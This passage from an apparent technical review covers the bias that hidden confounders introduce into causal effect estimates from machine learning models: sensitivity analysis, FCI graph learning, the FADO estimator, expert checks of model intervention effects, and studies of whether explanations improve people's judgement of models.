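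The analyst knows neither factor, but she can calculate what the true effect would be for different values of them:

| Effect of the hidden condition on recovery | 20 points more common among the treated | 40 points | 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.10 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| −0.4 | −0.06 | +0.02 | +0.10 |
| −0.6 | −0.02 | +0.10 | +0.22 |

The data do not show which cell is right, so she has to rely on medical knowledge.

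Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, replace the two factors with shares of variation, which have the same scale for any kind of hidden variable:

size of bias = √(R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D)) × S

R²_D is the share of the variation in treatment that U explains beyond the other inputs. R²_Y is the share of the variation in the outcome that U explains beyond the other inputs and the treatment. S is the standard deviation of the unexplained part of the outcome divided by that of the unexplained part of the treatment, and the analyst can estimate it. In the example, R²_D is 0.36, R²_Y is 0.115 and S is 0.944, which again gives a bias of 0.24.

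Their robustness value condenses this into one number. It is the value that both shares would need to have for the bias to equal the whole estimate. Writing f for the size of the estimate divided by S, the solution is

RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

For the estimate of −0.14, f is 0.148 and the robustness value is 0.138. A hidden cause that explains less than 13.8% of the remaining variation in both treatment and recovery could not reduce the estimate to zero.

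Severity explains only 11.5% of the remaining variation in recovery, but it reverses the sign of the effect because it also explains 36% of the variation in treatment. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) points out that a confounder can overturn a result even if the share of outcome variation it explains is below the robustness value, as long as the share of treatment variation it explains is far enough above it.

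Cinelli and Hazlett also recommend reporting the share of the outcome's variation that only the treatment explains, which is 2.2% here. A hidden cause that explained all the remaining variation in recovery would need to explain only 2.2% of the variation in treatment to eliminate the estimated effect. Neither measure improves with more data. With a million patients, the estimate would be far more precise, but the robustness value would still be 13.8%.

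Whether 13.8% is a lot depends on which hidden causes are plausible. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) notes that sensitivity analysis usually requires direct judgments about the size of biases. Many researchers make these judgments by comparing the hidden variable with recorded ones.

Cinelli and Hazlett do this in a study of whether being injured in attacks on villages in Darfur changed people's attitudes towards peace. Within a village the violence was largely indiscriminate, except that attackers targeted women for sexual assault. So one can argue that no hidden factor, such as living near the village centre, is as closely related to injury as gender is. Cinelli and Hazlett provide formal bounds for a confounder as strong as a chosen recorded variable, and warn against simply comparing the confounder with that variable's observed statistics, because confounding distorts those statistics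 too.

Formal sensitivity analyses were rare in leading political science journals in 2017. Of 64 papers that clearly described a causal strategy other than a randomised experiment, only four included one.

### Extending the formula to black-box models

The formula above is for linear models. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, extend it to models of any form. One quantity they study is the average of g(1, x) − g(0, x), where g is the expected outcome given the treatment and the other inputs. For an exact model, this is the average model intervention effect (AMIE). Their result therefore gives the difference between the AMIE of a model without U and the AMIE it would have with U as an input:

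bias = ρ × C_Y × C_D × S

C_Y is the square root of the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that U explains. C_D measures how much also knowing U would improve predictions of the treatment. For a yes/no treatment, C_D² is the relative gain in average precision, where precision is one divided by the variance. S again comes from the data. The new factor ρ, between −1 and 1, measures how closely the errors in predicting the outcome match the errors in the treatment weights. An analyst who knows nothing about ρ can set it to 1 to get a worst case.

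The bound covers false positives from colliders as well as ordinary confounding. In the hay fever example, the virus and hay fever are unrelated overall. But when the model also has the runny nose as an input, knowing about the virus raises the average precision of predicting hay fever by 45%. The virus also explains 55% of the remaining variation in absence from work. The bound allows a bias of up to 0.51 in either direction, while the actual bias is −0.128. It is loose because the errors for people with and without a runny nose have opposite signs and partly cancel.

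An analyst may find it easier to think about odds. In the treatment example, severe illness raises the odds of treatment from 1 for the average patient to 4, and mild illness lowers them to ¼. Chernozhukov and colleagues show how to turn a limit on the change in odds into a limit on C_D. If the odds change by a factor of at most 4, R²_D is at most 0.36, which is exactly its value for severity in this example. But they note that limiting the largest change in the odds is a stronger assumption than the bias formula requires, since the formula depends only on averages.

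If the analyst assumes that no hidden cause is stronger than severity in either respect, the true effect of treatment lies between −0.38 and +0.10. This range includes the correct value but does not show whether the treatment helps.

*ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each recorded variable contributes to confounding. The method compares the difference between treated and untreated cases after adjusting for only some variables with the effect after adjusting for all of them, then divides the gap among the variables. Severity, if it had been recorded, would receive the whole −0.24. These scores could help an analyst judge how strong a typical confounder is in her field. However, the method assumes that the recorded variables are sufficient to adjust for all confounding, so a hidden confounder would distort the scores.

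### Learning a graph that allows for hidden causes

Independences in the data sometimes reveal that a feature is not a cause, even when other variables are missing. The FCI algorithm (Fast Causal Inference), which Spirtes, Meek and Richardson published in 1995, looks for such patterns. It assumes the Markov condition, faithfulness and enough data for reliable tests of independence. In outline, it works like this:

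1. Connect every pair of variables, then disconnect any two that are independent given some set of the others.
2. Find three variables A – B – C where A and C are no longer connected. If the set that made A and C independent does not include B, then B is a collider, so draw arrowheads into B from both sides.
3. Use further rules to work out what these arrowheads imply for the other connections.

The result has four main kinds of connection:

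| Connection | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X → Y | X causes Y, directly or indirectly, and they may also share a hidden cause |
| X ↔ Y | Neither causes the other, and they share a hidden cause |
| X o→ Y | Y does not cause X, but X may cause Y, they may share a hidden cause, or both |
| X o–o Y | The data leave both ends open |

FCI works well in the hay fever example. Hay fever and absence from work are independent when nothing is held fixed, so the algorithm disconnects them. The runny nose was not needed to make them independent, so it must be a collider:

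hay fever o→ runny nose ←o off work

The arrowhead on the right means that a runny nose does not cause absence. Both conclusions are correct, even though both features have a non-zero AMIE. If the analyst specifies that tomorrow's absence can't cause today's runny nose, the connection becomes runny nose ↔ off work, which reveals a hidden cause.

Showing that something is a cause requires a more favourable pattern in the data. Suppose rain and a sprinkler occur independently and both wet the pavement, and people slip on wet pavement. Rain is associated with slipping, but not among days when the pavement is equally wet. If wetness and slipping had a hidden common cause, wetness would be a common effect (a collider) of rain and that hidden cause, so holding wetness fixed would make rain and slipping dependent. Since they are independent when wetness is held fixed, FCI can identify wetness as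 a cause of slipping.

The treatment example has no such pattern, because the only two recorded variables are associated. Even if we know the order of events, FCI returns treatment o→ recovery, which is consistent with a treatment that helps, harms or has no effect.

The graph also can't always distinguish direct from indirect causes. In the earlier lottery example, the scholarship stays associated with income whether or not the analyst holds the degree fixed. Because the scholarship was assigned at random, the graph would include scholarship → income. This arrow is right about the total effect but doesn't show that the effect passes entirely through the degree.

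Sani and colleagues train a black-box model on low-level inputs such as pixels, then run FCI on its predictions and a set of interpretable features. This can reveal what the model responds to when the interpretable features are not among its inputs. But the graph describes causes of the prediction, so an analyst who wants causes of the outcome has to run FCI on the recorded outcome instead.

### Using a partly known graph

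Experts may be able to draw much of a graph, including two-headed arrows where they suspect hidden common causes. The do-Shapley values of Jung and colleagues (2022) use this knowledge to divide an outcome among its causes. For any set of features S, they consider the expected outcome after setting those features to a case's values:

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

A feature's score is the average change in v when it joins the set, over every order in which one could add the features.

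In the blood pressure system, suppose people exercise for one hour a day on average, so their mean weight is 74 kg and their mean blood pressure is 155. A man who exercises for two hours and weighs 68 kg has an expected blood pressure of 150. There are two ways to get from 155 to 150:

- Setting exercise to two hours lowers blood pressure by 5, because weight falls too. Setting weight to 68 kg then changes nothing.
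- Setting weight to 68 kg lowers blood pressure by 3. Setting exercise to two hours then lowers it by another 2.

Exercise therefore scores −3.5 and weight −1.5. The scores add up to −5, so they avoid the double counting that occurs with total effects. But −3.5 is neither the total effect of an extra hour of exercise, which is −5, nor its direct effect, which is −2.

The data still determine every v(S) when some variables are hidden, provided no hidden common cause connects a variable to something it directly affects, whether through one two-headed arrow or a chain of them. A hidden fondness for snacks that raises both salt intake and weight meets this condition if salt does not itself affect weight. Hidden severity breaks it because severity affects both treatment and recovery, and treatment affects recovery. Even an analyst with the correct graph could not calculate the effect of treatment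 from these data.

### Concepts that nobody labelled

Explanations of text classifiers have a similar problem when they use concepts, such as whether a restaurant review praises the food, because annotators may not have labelled every concept that influences the classifier. Gao and Chen (2024) assume in *MCCE* that the classifier's output is a linear function of the complete set of concepts, so leaving some out can bias the estimated effects of the others.

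As a remedy, they take the vector of numbers that a language model computes for each text, remove everything in it that the labelled concepts predict linearly, and add what remains to the linear model as "pseudo-concepts".

They tested the method on CEBaB, which contains 2,299 restaurant reviews and thousands of edited versions, 15,089 texts in all. Editors changed one concept at a time, for instance turning praise for the food into criticism. Running the classifier on both versions gives the actual effect of the change on its output. Gao and Chen hid one or two of the four concepts (food, service, noise and ambiance) and measured the average distance between estimated and actual effects:

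| Classifier | Hidden concepts | S-learner | Causal proxy model | MCCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| BERT | 2 | 1.29 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| RoBERTa | 1 | 1.15 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| RoBERTa | 2 | 1.30 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

MCCE had smaller errors than the S-learner in every row and did about as well as the causal proxy model, which must be trained on edited reviews. Gao and Chen acknowledge that they used only one dataset.

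They attribute the improvement over the S-learner to reduced bias from hidden concepts. But with the least-squares fit they describe, pseudo-concepts can't change the coefficients of the labelled concepts. Suppose the output is food + service, and service equals 0.5 × food plus an unrelated part. A regression on food alone gives food a coefficient of 1.5 instead of 1, because food and service overlap. The method removes that overlap from the pseudo-concept, leaving only the unrelated part of service, so adding the pseudo-concept doesn't change the coefficient.

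A more likely explanation is that the pseudo-concepts improve the fit. Both methods predict the output for the edited review, then subtract the classifier's actual output for the original. The S-learner's estimate therefore includes its error in fitting the original review, and pseudo-concepts reduce that error. This helps estimate the effect of an edit, but it does not solve the problem of omitted variables.

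### A network trained on simulated causes

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, train a neural network to estimate causal effects directly from a table of data. The training has three steps, repeated many times:

1. Draw a random causal system from one of 11 families, some of which have a hidden confounder.
2. Simulate a table of data from the system, and calculate the effect of intervening on each feature.
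3. Adjust the network so that its estimates from the table are closer to these true effects.

The trained network takes a new table and estimates the total effect of every feature at once. Each estimate is the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when someone moves the feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. FADO therefore estimates a different quantity from the model intervention effect (MIE), which holds the other inputs fixed.

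Flaxman and colleagues tested it on 200 new systems from each family:

| Family | Correlation with the true effects | Mean error on effects that are truly zero | Correlation for a simple association measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Linear with a hidden confounder | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.60 |

With a hidden confounder, FADO was only moderately better than the association measure, and its errors on features with no effect were about eight times as large as without one.

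Knowledge of the causal system helped most in these cases. In a separate test with hidden confounders, do-Shapley values calculated from the true system correlated at 0.94 with the total effects, compared with 0.80 for FADO. In another comparison, estimates based on FCI reached 0.24, compared with 0.83 for FADO. That comparison puts FCI at a disadvantage, because its graph often leaves a feature's effect undetermined and the test requires a number for every feature.

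### Why the simulated systems matter

When several causal systems fit the data equally well, FADO's answer depends on how common each was in its training. Flaxman and colleagues give an example with two normally distributed variables whose correlation is 0.6. The effect of X is 1.2 on FADO's scale if X causes Y and 0 if Y causes X, but both systems produce identical data.

An ideal network trained on both equally often would output 0.6, which is wrong in either case. If X were the cause in 80% of the matching systems in its training data, it would output 0.96. More data from the same system would not bring the output closer to the truth. Flaxman and colleagues prove that no estimator using only the data can have a worst-case squared error below 0.36 here.

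Hidden confounders create the same problem. When one of FADO's linear training systems has a hidden confounder, that confounder affects three recorded variables. Severity in hospital records may not behave like this, and if it doesn't, the network's average over simulated systems may be far from the true effect.

Like a sensitivity analysis, FADO gives an answer that depends on assumptions about what is hidden, but it returns a single estimate instead of showing how the answer changes with those assumptions.

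### Results on real data

Flaxman and colleagues tested FADO on a marketing experiment that randomly assigned 42,613 customers to receive an e-mail about men's merchandise or no e-mail. The outcome was whether a customer visited the website. They added several artificial columns that had no effect on the outcome, including a proxy for the e-mail and a noisy copy of the outcome, and gave the network no indication of which column was the treatment.

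| Column | Effect | FADO's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail | +0.22 | −0.01 |
| Proxy for the e-mail | 0 | +0.16 |
| Noisy copy of the outcome | 0 | +1.03 |

FADO missed the effect of the e-mail and gave its largest estimate to a column that cannot affect visits at all. It did better on 124 other randomised trials without artificial columns, where its estimates correlated with the trial results at 0.85. CausalPFN, a method designed for a single known treatment, reached 0.96. But the treatments in these trials were random, so the correlations are weak evidence of how well either method deals with hidden confounding.

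Another test used real features with simulated outcomes and included proxies that were noisy copies of a hidden confounder. The true effect of these proxies is zero. FADO's average estimate for them was between 0.34 and 0.81, depending on the type of outcome, while an ordinary regression on all the features gave between 0.06 and 0.37. The regression was less misleading here than FADO, which is designed to find causes, because the regression holds the other features fixed, as an MIE does.

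### What an experiment settles

Assigning a feature at random removes every influence on it, including ones nobody has thought of. If doctors in the treatment example tossed a coin to decide whether to treat each patient, the expected difference in recovery would be the true +0.10. With 100 patients in each group, the standard error would be about 0.067. A trial of that size would usually be large enough to reject the model's −0.14, but too small to show reliably that the treatment helps. With 500 in each group, the standard error would be 0.03, and the trial would usually detect the benefit.

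A physical device gives an unusually direct comparison between estimated and experimental effects. Flaxman and colleagues used a light tunnel from the Causal Chambers project, in which experimenters can set each light source and measure what happens to a light sensor. They compared the measured effects with three estimates from 10,000 observations:

| Feature | Measured effect | FADO | Association only | Adjusted using the known graph |
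|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue light | 1.70 | 0.66 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Green light | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Red light | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Infrared sensor | 0 | 0.92 | 1.38 | 0.03 |
| Current sensor | 0 | 0.42 | 1.35 | −0.01 |

The light settings were random, so simple association was enough to estimate their effects. The infrared and current sensors only respond to the lights, but both association and FADO gave them large effects, and FADO ranked the infrared sensor above every light. Adjusting with the known graph gave estimates close to the measured effect in all five rows.

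The experiment also has to measure the same kind of effect as the model. Randomly assigning people to exercise would measure its total effect on blood pressure, while a model with weight as an input shows only the direct effect. To check the direct effect, the experimenters would also have to hold each person's weight constant. Comparing only people who ended up at the same weight would not do the same thing, because weight may share a hidden cause with blood pressure and would then be a collider.

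### What a change of environment settles

When an experiment is impossible, comparing data from places with different practices can help reveal a missing cause. If the features include every direct cause of the outcome, and the process that produces the outcome is the same everywhere, an exact model's MIE for a given case should also be the same everywhere. At a hospital that treats severe and mild cases equally often, the MIE of the treatment would be +0.10 instead of −0.14. An analyst could conclude from this difference that a cause is missing or that the treatment works differently in the two hospitals, but could not tell which explanation is correct.

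Agreement between hospitals is weaker evidence. Suppose another hospital has the same mix of patients as the original one but treats all the severe cases and 60% of the mild ones. Its recovery rate is 35% among treated patients and 50% among untreated patients, so its MIE is −0.15. This is close to the original −0.14, but both values are wrong.

Comparing the two hospitals as a whole gives a better answer. The original hospital treats 50% of its patients and 35% recover. The other treats 80% and 38% recover. If the difference in treatment is the only reason for the difference in recovery, the effect of treatment is

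(0.38 − 0.35) / (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.10

which is correct, even though neither hospital recorded severity. The calculation depends on the hospitals being alike in every other respect that matters for recovery. If better nursing at the second hospital raised every patient's chance of recovery by 0.03, the same calculation would give 0.20, twice the true effect.

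## Using the effects to judge whether a model is trustworthy

An analyst who has neither an experiment nor data from a second hospital may still be able to consult people who know the subject. Cheng and colleagues suggest that experts can use average model intervention effects (AMIEs) to decide whether to trust a model. Their argument has four steps:

1. Experts know the direct causes of the outcome.
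2. The features with non-zero AMIEs are the ones that the model treats as direct causes.
3. If the two lists agree, the model follows the real mechanism.
4. A model that follows the real mechanism deserves more trust.

In the paper's hypothetical example, two black-box models predict how much of a protein a cell produces. The models have the same test accuracy, but different genes have non-zero AMIEs in each. Biologists would compare the two sets of genes and choose the model whose set fits better with what they know.

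Step 2 can fail when a cause is missing from the data, as in earlier examples such as hay fever and the runny nose. Step 3 can fail even if the lists match. In the treatment example with unrecorded severity, a doctor who compared the lists would find nothing wrong, although the AMIE has the wrong sign. Experts should therefore also check the sign and rough size of each effect.

### The Insurance and Water experiments

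Cheng and colleagues tested the idea on two published networks with known direct causes. For each network, they trained a logistic regression and a random forest on 70% of the data, then ranked the features by their AMIEs on the remaining 30%.

In the Insurance network, the outcome is the cost of a claim for the insured car, and its direct causes are the damage to the car, its value and whether someone stole it. Both models were 98.6% accurate. These are the seven highest-ranked columns for each:

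| Rank | Logistic regression | AMIE | Random forest | AMIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Damage: severe | 0.175 | Damage: severe | 0.261 |
| 2 | Damage: none | 0.148 | Damage: none | 0.197 |
| 3 | Damage: mild | 0.092 | Damage: moderate | 0.188 |
| 4 | Theft: false | 0.065 | Accident: severe | 0.173 |
| 5 | Theft: true | 0.065 | Accident: moderate | 0.158 |
| 6 | Damage: moderate | 0.065 | Cost of other car: thousand | 0.139 |
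| 7 | Accident: none | 0.063 | Theft: true | 0.132 |

The top six columns for logistic regression all belong to direct causes. The random forest ranks a severe accident fourth, although accidents affect the cost only through other variables, such as the damage. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the logistic regression may better reflect the process that generated the data, and that experts who know the direct causes could use the AMIEs to choose it over the random forest.

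The choice is clear only to someone who already knows the direct causes. In the logistic regression, the sixth column has an AMIE of 0.0650, the seventh 0.0633, and the eighth only 0.0176. An analyst looking for a cut-off would probably put it after the seventh column, which is not a direct cause. The top six columns represent only two of the three direct causes, because no column for the car's value is in the top ten.

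The Water network contains concentrations measured every 15 minutes. The outcome is one concentration at 12:45, and its direct causes are three concentrations at 12:30, one of them its own earlier value. The logistic regression was 82.3% accurate and the random forest 85.0%. In both models, the two columns with the highest AMIEs belong to the earlier value of the outcome. The next five match the direct causes poorly, since only one belongs to a direct cause in the logistic regression and none do in the random forest.

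Cheng and colleagues attribute the weaker match to the models' lower accuracy, which they take as a sign that the models capture the mechanism less well. But the more accurate of the two models matches slightly worse. Low accuracy can also come from chance in the outcome, which would limit the accuracy of even an exact model.

They also compared the AMIE with each model's built-in importance measure (coefficients for logistic regression, permutation importance for the random forest) and with Shapley effects, which divide the variation in a model's predictions among its features. The table shows how many of the highest-ranked columns belong to direct causes.

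| Data and model | Columns considered | AMIE | Built-in importance | Shapley effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance, logistic regression | Top 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Insurance, random forest | Top 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Water, logistic regression | Top 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Water, random forest | Top 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the AMIE ranking is closest to the truth. It has more correct columns in only one of the four comparisons, though it often ranks them higher. For the Insurance forest, the top three columns by AMIE are correct, while the top two by Shapley effects both describe accidents. Counting columns also favours causes with many categories. In the first row, the coefficients' four correct columns represent all three direct causes, while the AMIE's six represent two.

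### What a disagreement between models proves

If two models with the same inputs both satisfy the exact-model assumption, they both give the true probability P(y | x) for every combination of features that occurs, so their predictions for those combinations are identical. Their model intervention effects (MIEs) are also identical wherever both values of the changed feature occur with the same values of the other features. If the MIEs differ there, at least one model is not exact.

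Equal accuracy doesn't rule this out, because accuracy usually depends only on whether each prediction is above or below 0.5. In the ice cream example, the exact model and the one that ignores temperature never predict a probability above 0.3, so both forecast "no drowning" every week and are right 80% of the time. But the AMIE of sales is 0 in the exact model and 0.12 in the other.

An expert would correctly reject the second model, but the analyst could also have found the problem without her by comparing the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. It is 0.150 for the exact model and 0.156 for the second. An exact model always has the lowest expected squared error, so with enough new cases this comparison can reveal errors that don't show up in accuracy.

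*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) notes that models trained on the same data often differ greatly because they can reach their decisions in many ways. When two models disagree about an effect, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Agreement doesn't show that either is right, because any two exact models of the treatment data would agree on the same wrong effect.

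The Insurance results don't even prove that one of the models is inexact. Every comparison involves an impossible car because of the one-hot coding, and two models could be exact for all real cars but still give different predictions for impossible ones.

### When experts are wrong about the causes

Experts may know what causes an outcome without knowing which causes are direct. Almost any insurance expert would say that a severe accident raises the cost of a claim. She would be right about the total effect, because the accident raises the cost through the damage. But she might then approve of the random forest for ranking severe accidents fourth, even though that ranking counts against it. To use the test properly, she has to consider whether an accident would still affect the cost if the damage, the car's value and theft all stayed the same.

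Experts can also share a mistaken theory. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers mainly on stress and excess acid. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium was a major cause. If doctors in 1975 had compared a model that relied on stress with one that relied on signs of this infection, most would probably have chosen the stress model. Experts who judge models by whether they agree with current beliefs will tend to reject models that could correct those beliefs.

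The test is also least necessary when experts can list every direct cause, because an analyst could then just train the model on those features, as Li and colleagues recommend. It is more useful when experts know only that certain features cannot matter. For instance, if the brand of scanner has a large effect on a model's cancer diagnoses, that is a good reason to investigate, even if nobody knows all the causes of the disease.

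### Trusting a model's predictions

A feature can improve predictions without being a cause. Suppose the outcome Y equals a cause X with a variance of 1, but the dataset contains only a noisy measurement of X, where the noise has a variance of 0.25. Another feature Z has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with X, but no effect on Y. The best linear prediction, with all means at zero, is

0.59 × measurement + 0.33 × Z

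Z receives weight because it helps correct the noise in the measurement. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) derives this effect of measurement error for linear models more generally. An expert who rejected the model for relying on Z would lose the best available forecast. If conditions stay the same, testing the model on new cases is better evidence of its accuracy than a list of causes.

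The situation is different if conditions change. In Li and colleagues' wine example, quality and the market both affect the price, and quality itself depends on several factors. The region where the grapes grow affects quality only through those factors, so a model that uses them to predict quality works equally well in every region. But a model that also uses price will overestimate the quality of wines in a more expensive market. Cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on cases held back from training, won't reveal the problem if all the data come from one market.

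They simulated this with three yes/no causes:

quality = 1 + 10X₁ + 10X₂ + 10X₃ + noise
price = 1 + 0.8 × quality + noise

In the expensive market, prices are 2 higher. The table gives the errors of models trained in the cheap market.

| Method | With price, cheap market | With price, expensive market | Causes only, cheap market | Causes only, expensive market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.61 | 1.57 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
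| Neural network | 0.61 | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 3.96 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Decision tree | 0.89 | 4.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The results for linear regression agree with a direct calculation of the mean squared error. Both noise terms have a variance of 1, so the best weight for price, once the causes are known, is 0.8/(1 + 0.8²) = 0.488. Raising the price by 2 raises every prediction by 0.976, which adds 0.976² = 0.95 to the original error of 0.61. Including the price is therefore a good choice only for someone who will keep selling in the cheap market and doesn't plan to expand.

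Li and colleagues also used gene measurements from lung cancer studies in three laboratories. They trained models on 70% of the 156 cases from Harvard, using either 90 genes or the three that a search algorithm identified as direct causes. On cases from Stanford, the average error rates ranged from 8.6% to 12.3% with 90 genes and from 2.0% to 7.2% with three, depending on the method.

These results are less clear than those for wine. One of the two classes makes up only about 11% of each laboratory's cases, so always guessing the other class would be wrong only about 11% of the time. The Stanford test samples contained only about 14 cases each. Cancer changes gene activity, so the three genes may be effects of the disease. A model with 90 inputs and about 109 training cases can also easily fit noise. Comparing the three genes with three other strongly associated genes would help show whether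 the improvement came from choosing causes or just from using fewer inputs.

The theory behind the recommendation is stronger. *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (2019) explains that the relationship between an outcome and its direct causes stays the same when someone intervenes on any of the features, but its relationship with other features may change. As in the comparison between hospitals, this holds only if no direct cause is missing and the process producing the outcome is unchanged. For example, if wine critics changed their idea of quality, even a model built on the causes of quality would fail.

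*Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) finds that causal constraints can improve predictions when the correlations among the features change, but notes that choosing features for causal reasons doesn't always help. Some non-causal associations are also stable. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a genetic condition that causes both a disease's symptoms and visible abnormalities in medical scans. The abnormalities don't cause the symptoms, but a model that uses them to predict the diagnosis might still work in another population, because both links are biological.

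### Trusting a model to choose actions

Someone who wants to change an outcome needs more than stable predictions. In *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, Zapata Gonzalez (2026) simulated a factory where batch size affects both the number of workers and energy use, but the number of workers doesn't affect energy use. He trained ordinary models on all the features, and causal models that followed the correct causal graph. He tested their predictions on new batches and also used them to estimate how much energy the factory would use if every batch had 300 units. The table gives the total error as a percentage of total energy use.

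| Method | Ordinary, new batches | Ordinary, 300 units | Causal, new batches | Causal, 300 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised additive model | 0.22 | 10.2 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Linear regression | 0.74 | 41.5 | 9.50 | 6.19 |
| XGBoost | 3.43 | 11.5 | 3.55 | 0.74 |
| Random forest | 7.81 | 8.66 | 7.64 | 0.68 |

Among these ordinary models, the random forest was the worst at predicting new batches but the best at predicting the effect of the change. Linear regression's error was below 1% on new batches but above 40% on the effect of the change. A manager who chose a model by its test accuracy could therefore have made a very poor decision.

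The number of workers had substantial importance in the ordinary models. This supports Cheng and colleagues, because an engineer who knew that workers don't affect energy use could have spotted the problem from a list of effects. But removing the number of workers might not have been enough to fix the problem. The ordinary models kept all the other inputs fixed when batch size changed, while the causal models allowed them to change too. Part of the difference between the models' results may therefore be the difference between direct and total effects, as with exercise and weight.

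The causal models were also given the correct graph, which a real factory would not have. On four benchmark datasets, their typical error for interventions was between 104% and 109%, compared with 112% to 116% for the ordinary models. Knowing the graph helped, but errors this large would make any of the models unreliable for choosing interventions.

### Models that imitate a labelling rule

Sometimes a model is meant to learn how people make a decision, such as how they sort photographs into categories. Cheng and colleagues argue that such a classifier is not trustworthy if the features with non-zero AMIEs mostly describe an image's style or background.

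This is a useful warning, but the AMIE doesn't show where the problem lies. If people labeled the photos by looking only at the animals, a background effect means that the model has not learned their rule. But if the background influenced their labels, the model may have learned their rule perfectly. And if every cow in the data stands on grass and every camel on sand, the data can't show whether the animal or the ground determined the label. A model that uses the animal and one that uses the ground would be equally accurate on photos like these, and would differ only on photos that break the pattern, such as a cow on a beach.

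A model that follows the labelling rule faithfully also shouldn't be trusted if the rule is bad. Suppose managers invited 60% of qualified men to interviews but only 40% of equally qualified women. An exact model of their decisions would give being a woman an effect of −0.2. Sex is a direct cause of the label here, so the model has the rule right, but a company should not use the model to choose applicants. Experts have to judge whether the labelling rule is fair and sensible as well as whether the model has learned it.

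### Explanations that highlight what stands out

Checking an image classifier is harder because a background or a watermark covers many pixels. Analysts usually rely on attribution methods, which score each pixel. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) used one of these methods to show that a classifier had apparently learned to recognise horses by a photographer's watermark.

Clark and colleagues tested whether such scores really reveal what a model has learned. They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and trained neural networks on three versions of the data:

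- In the confounded version, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a translucent watermark.
- In the balanced version, half the images of each animal had it.
- In the third version, no image had it.

The first group of networks learned to use the watermark. Clark and colleagues measured performance by the probability that a network gives a random dog image a higher "dog" score than a random cat image. For the first group, this probability was 0.92 on confounded test images but 0.79 on balanced ones. Networks trained on balanced images scored about 0.89 on both.

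If attribution scores reflected this difference, the watermark should have scored much higher in the confounded networks. Clark and colleagues applied five attribution methods to every test image, with and without the watermark. Adding the watermark raised the importance of that area from about the image's average to about twice that, however the network had been trained. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, depending on the method, while whether the network came from the confounded or the balanced group explained only 2% or 3%.

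A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no network, gave similar results. When Clark and colleagues reversed the numerical coding of colours, so that dark pixels had high values, three of the five methods no longer gave extra importance to the watermark. They conclude that the scores depend mostly on how much a feature stands out. In a second study, with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, four of the five methods gave more importance to lightness in brighter images, whether or not lightness had been informative in training.

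The study used one type of network and default settings, so other combinations may do better. It also did not test the MIE. Clark and colleagues had each test image with and without the watermark, so they could have compared the network's predictions for the two versions. This would probably distinguish the groups better, because a network that associates the watermark with dogs should give a higher "dog" score when the watermark is present. But it requires someone to suspect the watermark in advance and have a realistic image without it.

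Even a correct finding that a model uses the watermark would not justify rejecting the model. A network may be subtracting the watermark from the animal behind it, much as the best prediction in the clinic example subtracted the weight of the coat. Clark and colleagues point out that "correcting" such a model could make it less accurate.

### Whether explanations improve people's judgement

The argument for trust also assumes that people judge models better when they see explanations. Recent experiments give reasons to doubt this, although they did not test lists of MIEs.

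*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes an online experiment with a biased model. Some participants saw a basic explanation, and others saw the same one with extra material, such as statistics on the model's accuracy. The researchers tested whether the additions would persuade people that the model was fair and useful, and concluded that such material creates unjustified support for discriminatory models. A high accuracy figure beside a list of AMIEs might have the same effect.

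Explanations can also be persuasive without being accurate. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged whether a language model's answers were correct. They rated the model's reasoning traces, the text it generates before answering, as helpful 56.5% of the time, less often than any other kind of explanation. They gave the highest ratings to explanations generated afterwards and independently of that reasoning. Participants became worse at detecting wrong answers as the explanations became more convincing.

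Even an accurate explanation may add little to what people already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes estimating in advance how much an explanation could improve decisions. It analyzes an earlier experiment in which participants judged the sentiment of reviews, and finds that most types of explanation offered almost nothing beyond what participants could do without them. The estimate would have predicted the experiment's disappointing results.

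Some older studies are more encouraging. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a study with 17 non-experts found that a full account of how a recommendation system worked helped them understand it. But in a study with 100 participants, longer explanations made people slower and less satisfied, which is a concern for a list with 80 columns. In another study, with 60 participants, meaningless explanations made it harder for people to judge how well a system performed.

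Most of these participants were not specialists assessing models in their own field, so the results may not apply to the biologists Cheng and colleagues have in mind. A more direct test would be to give specialists pairs of equally accurate models, one of which is known to fail in a new setting, and compare how often they choose the better model with and without a list of effects.
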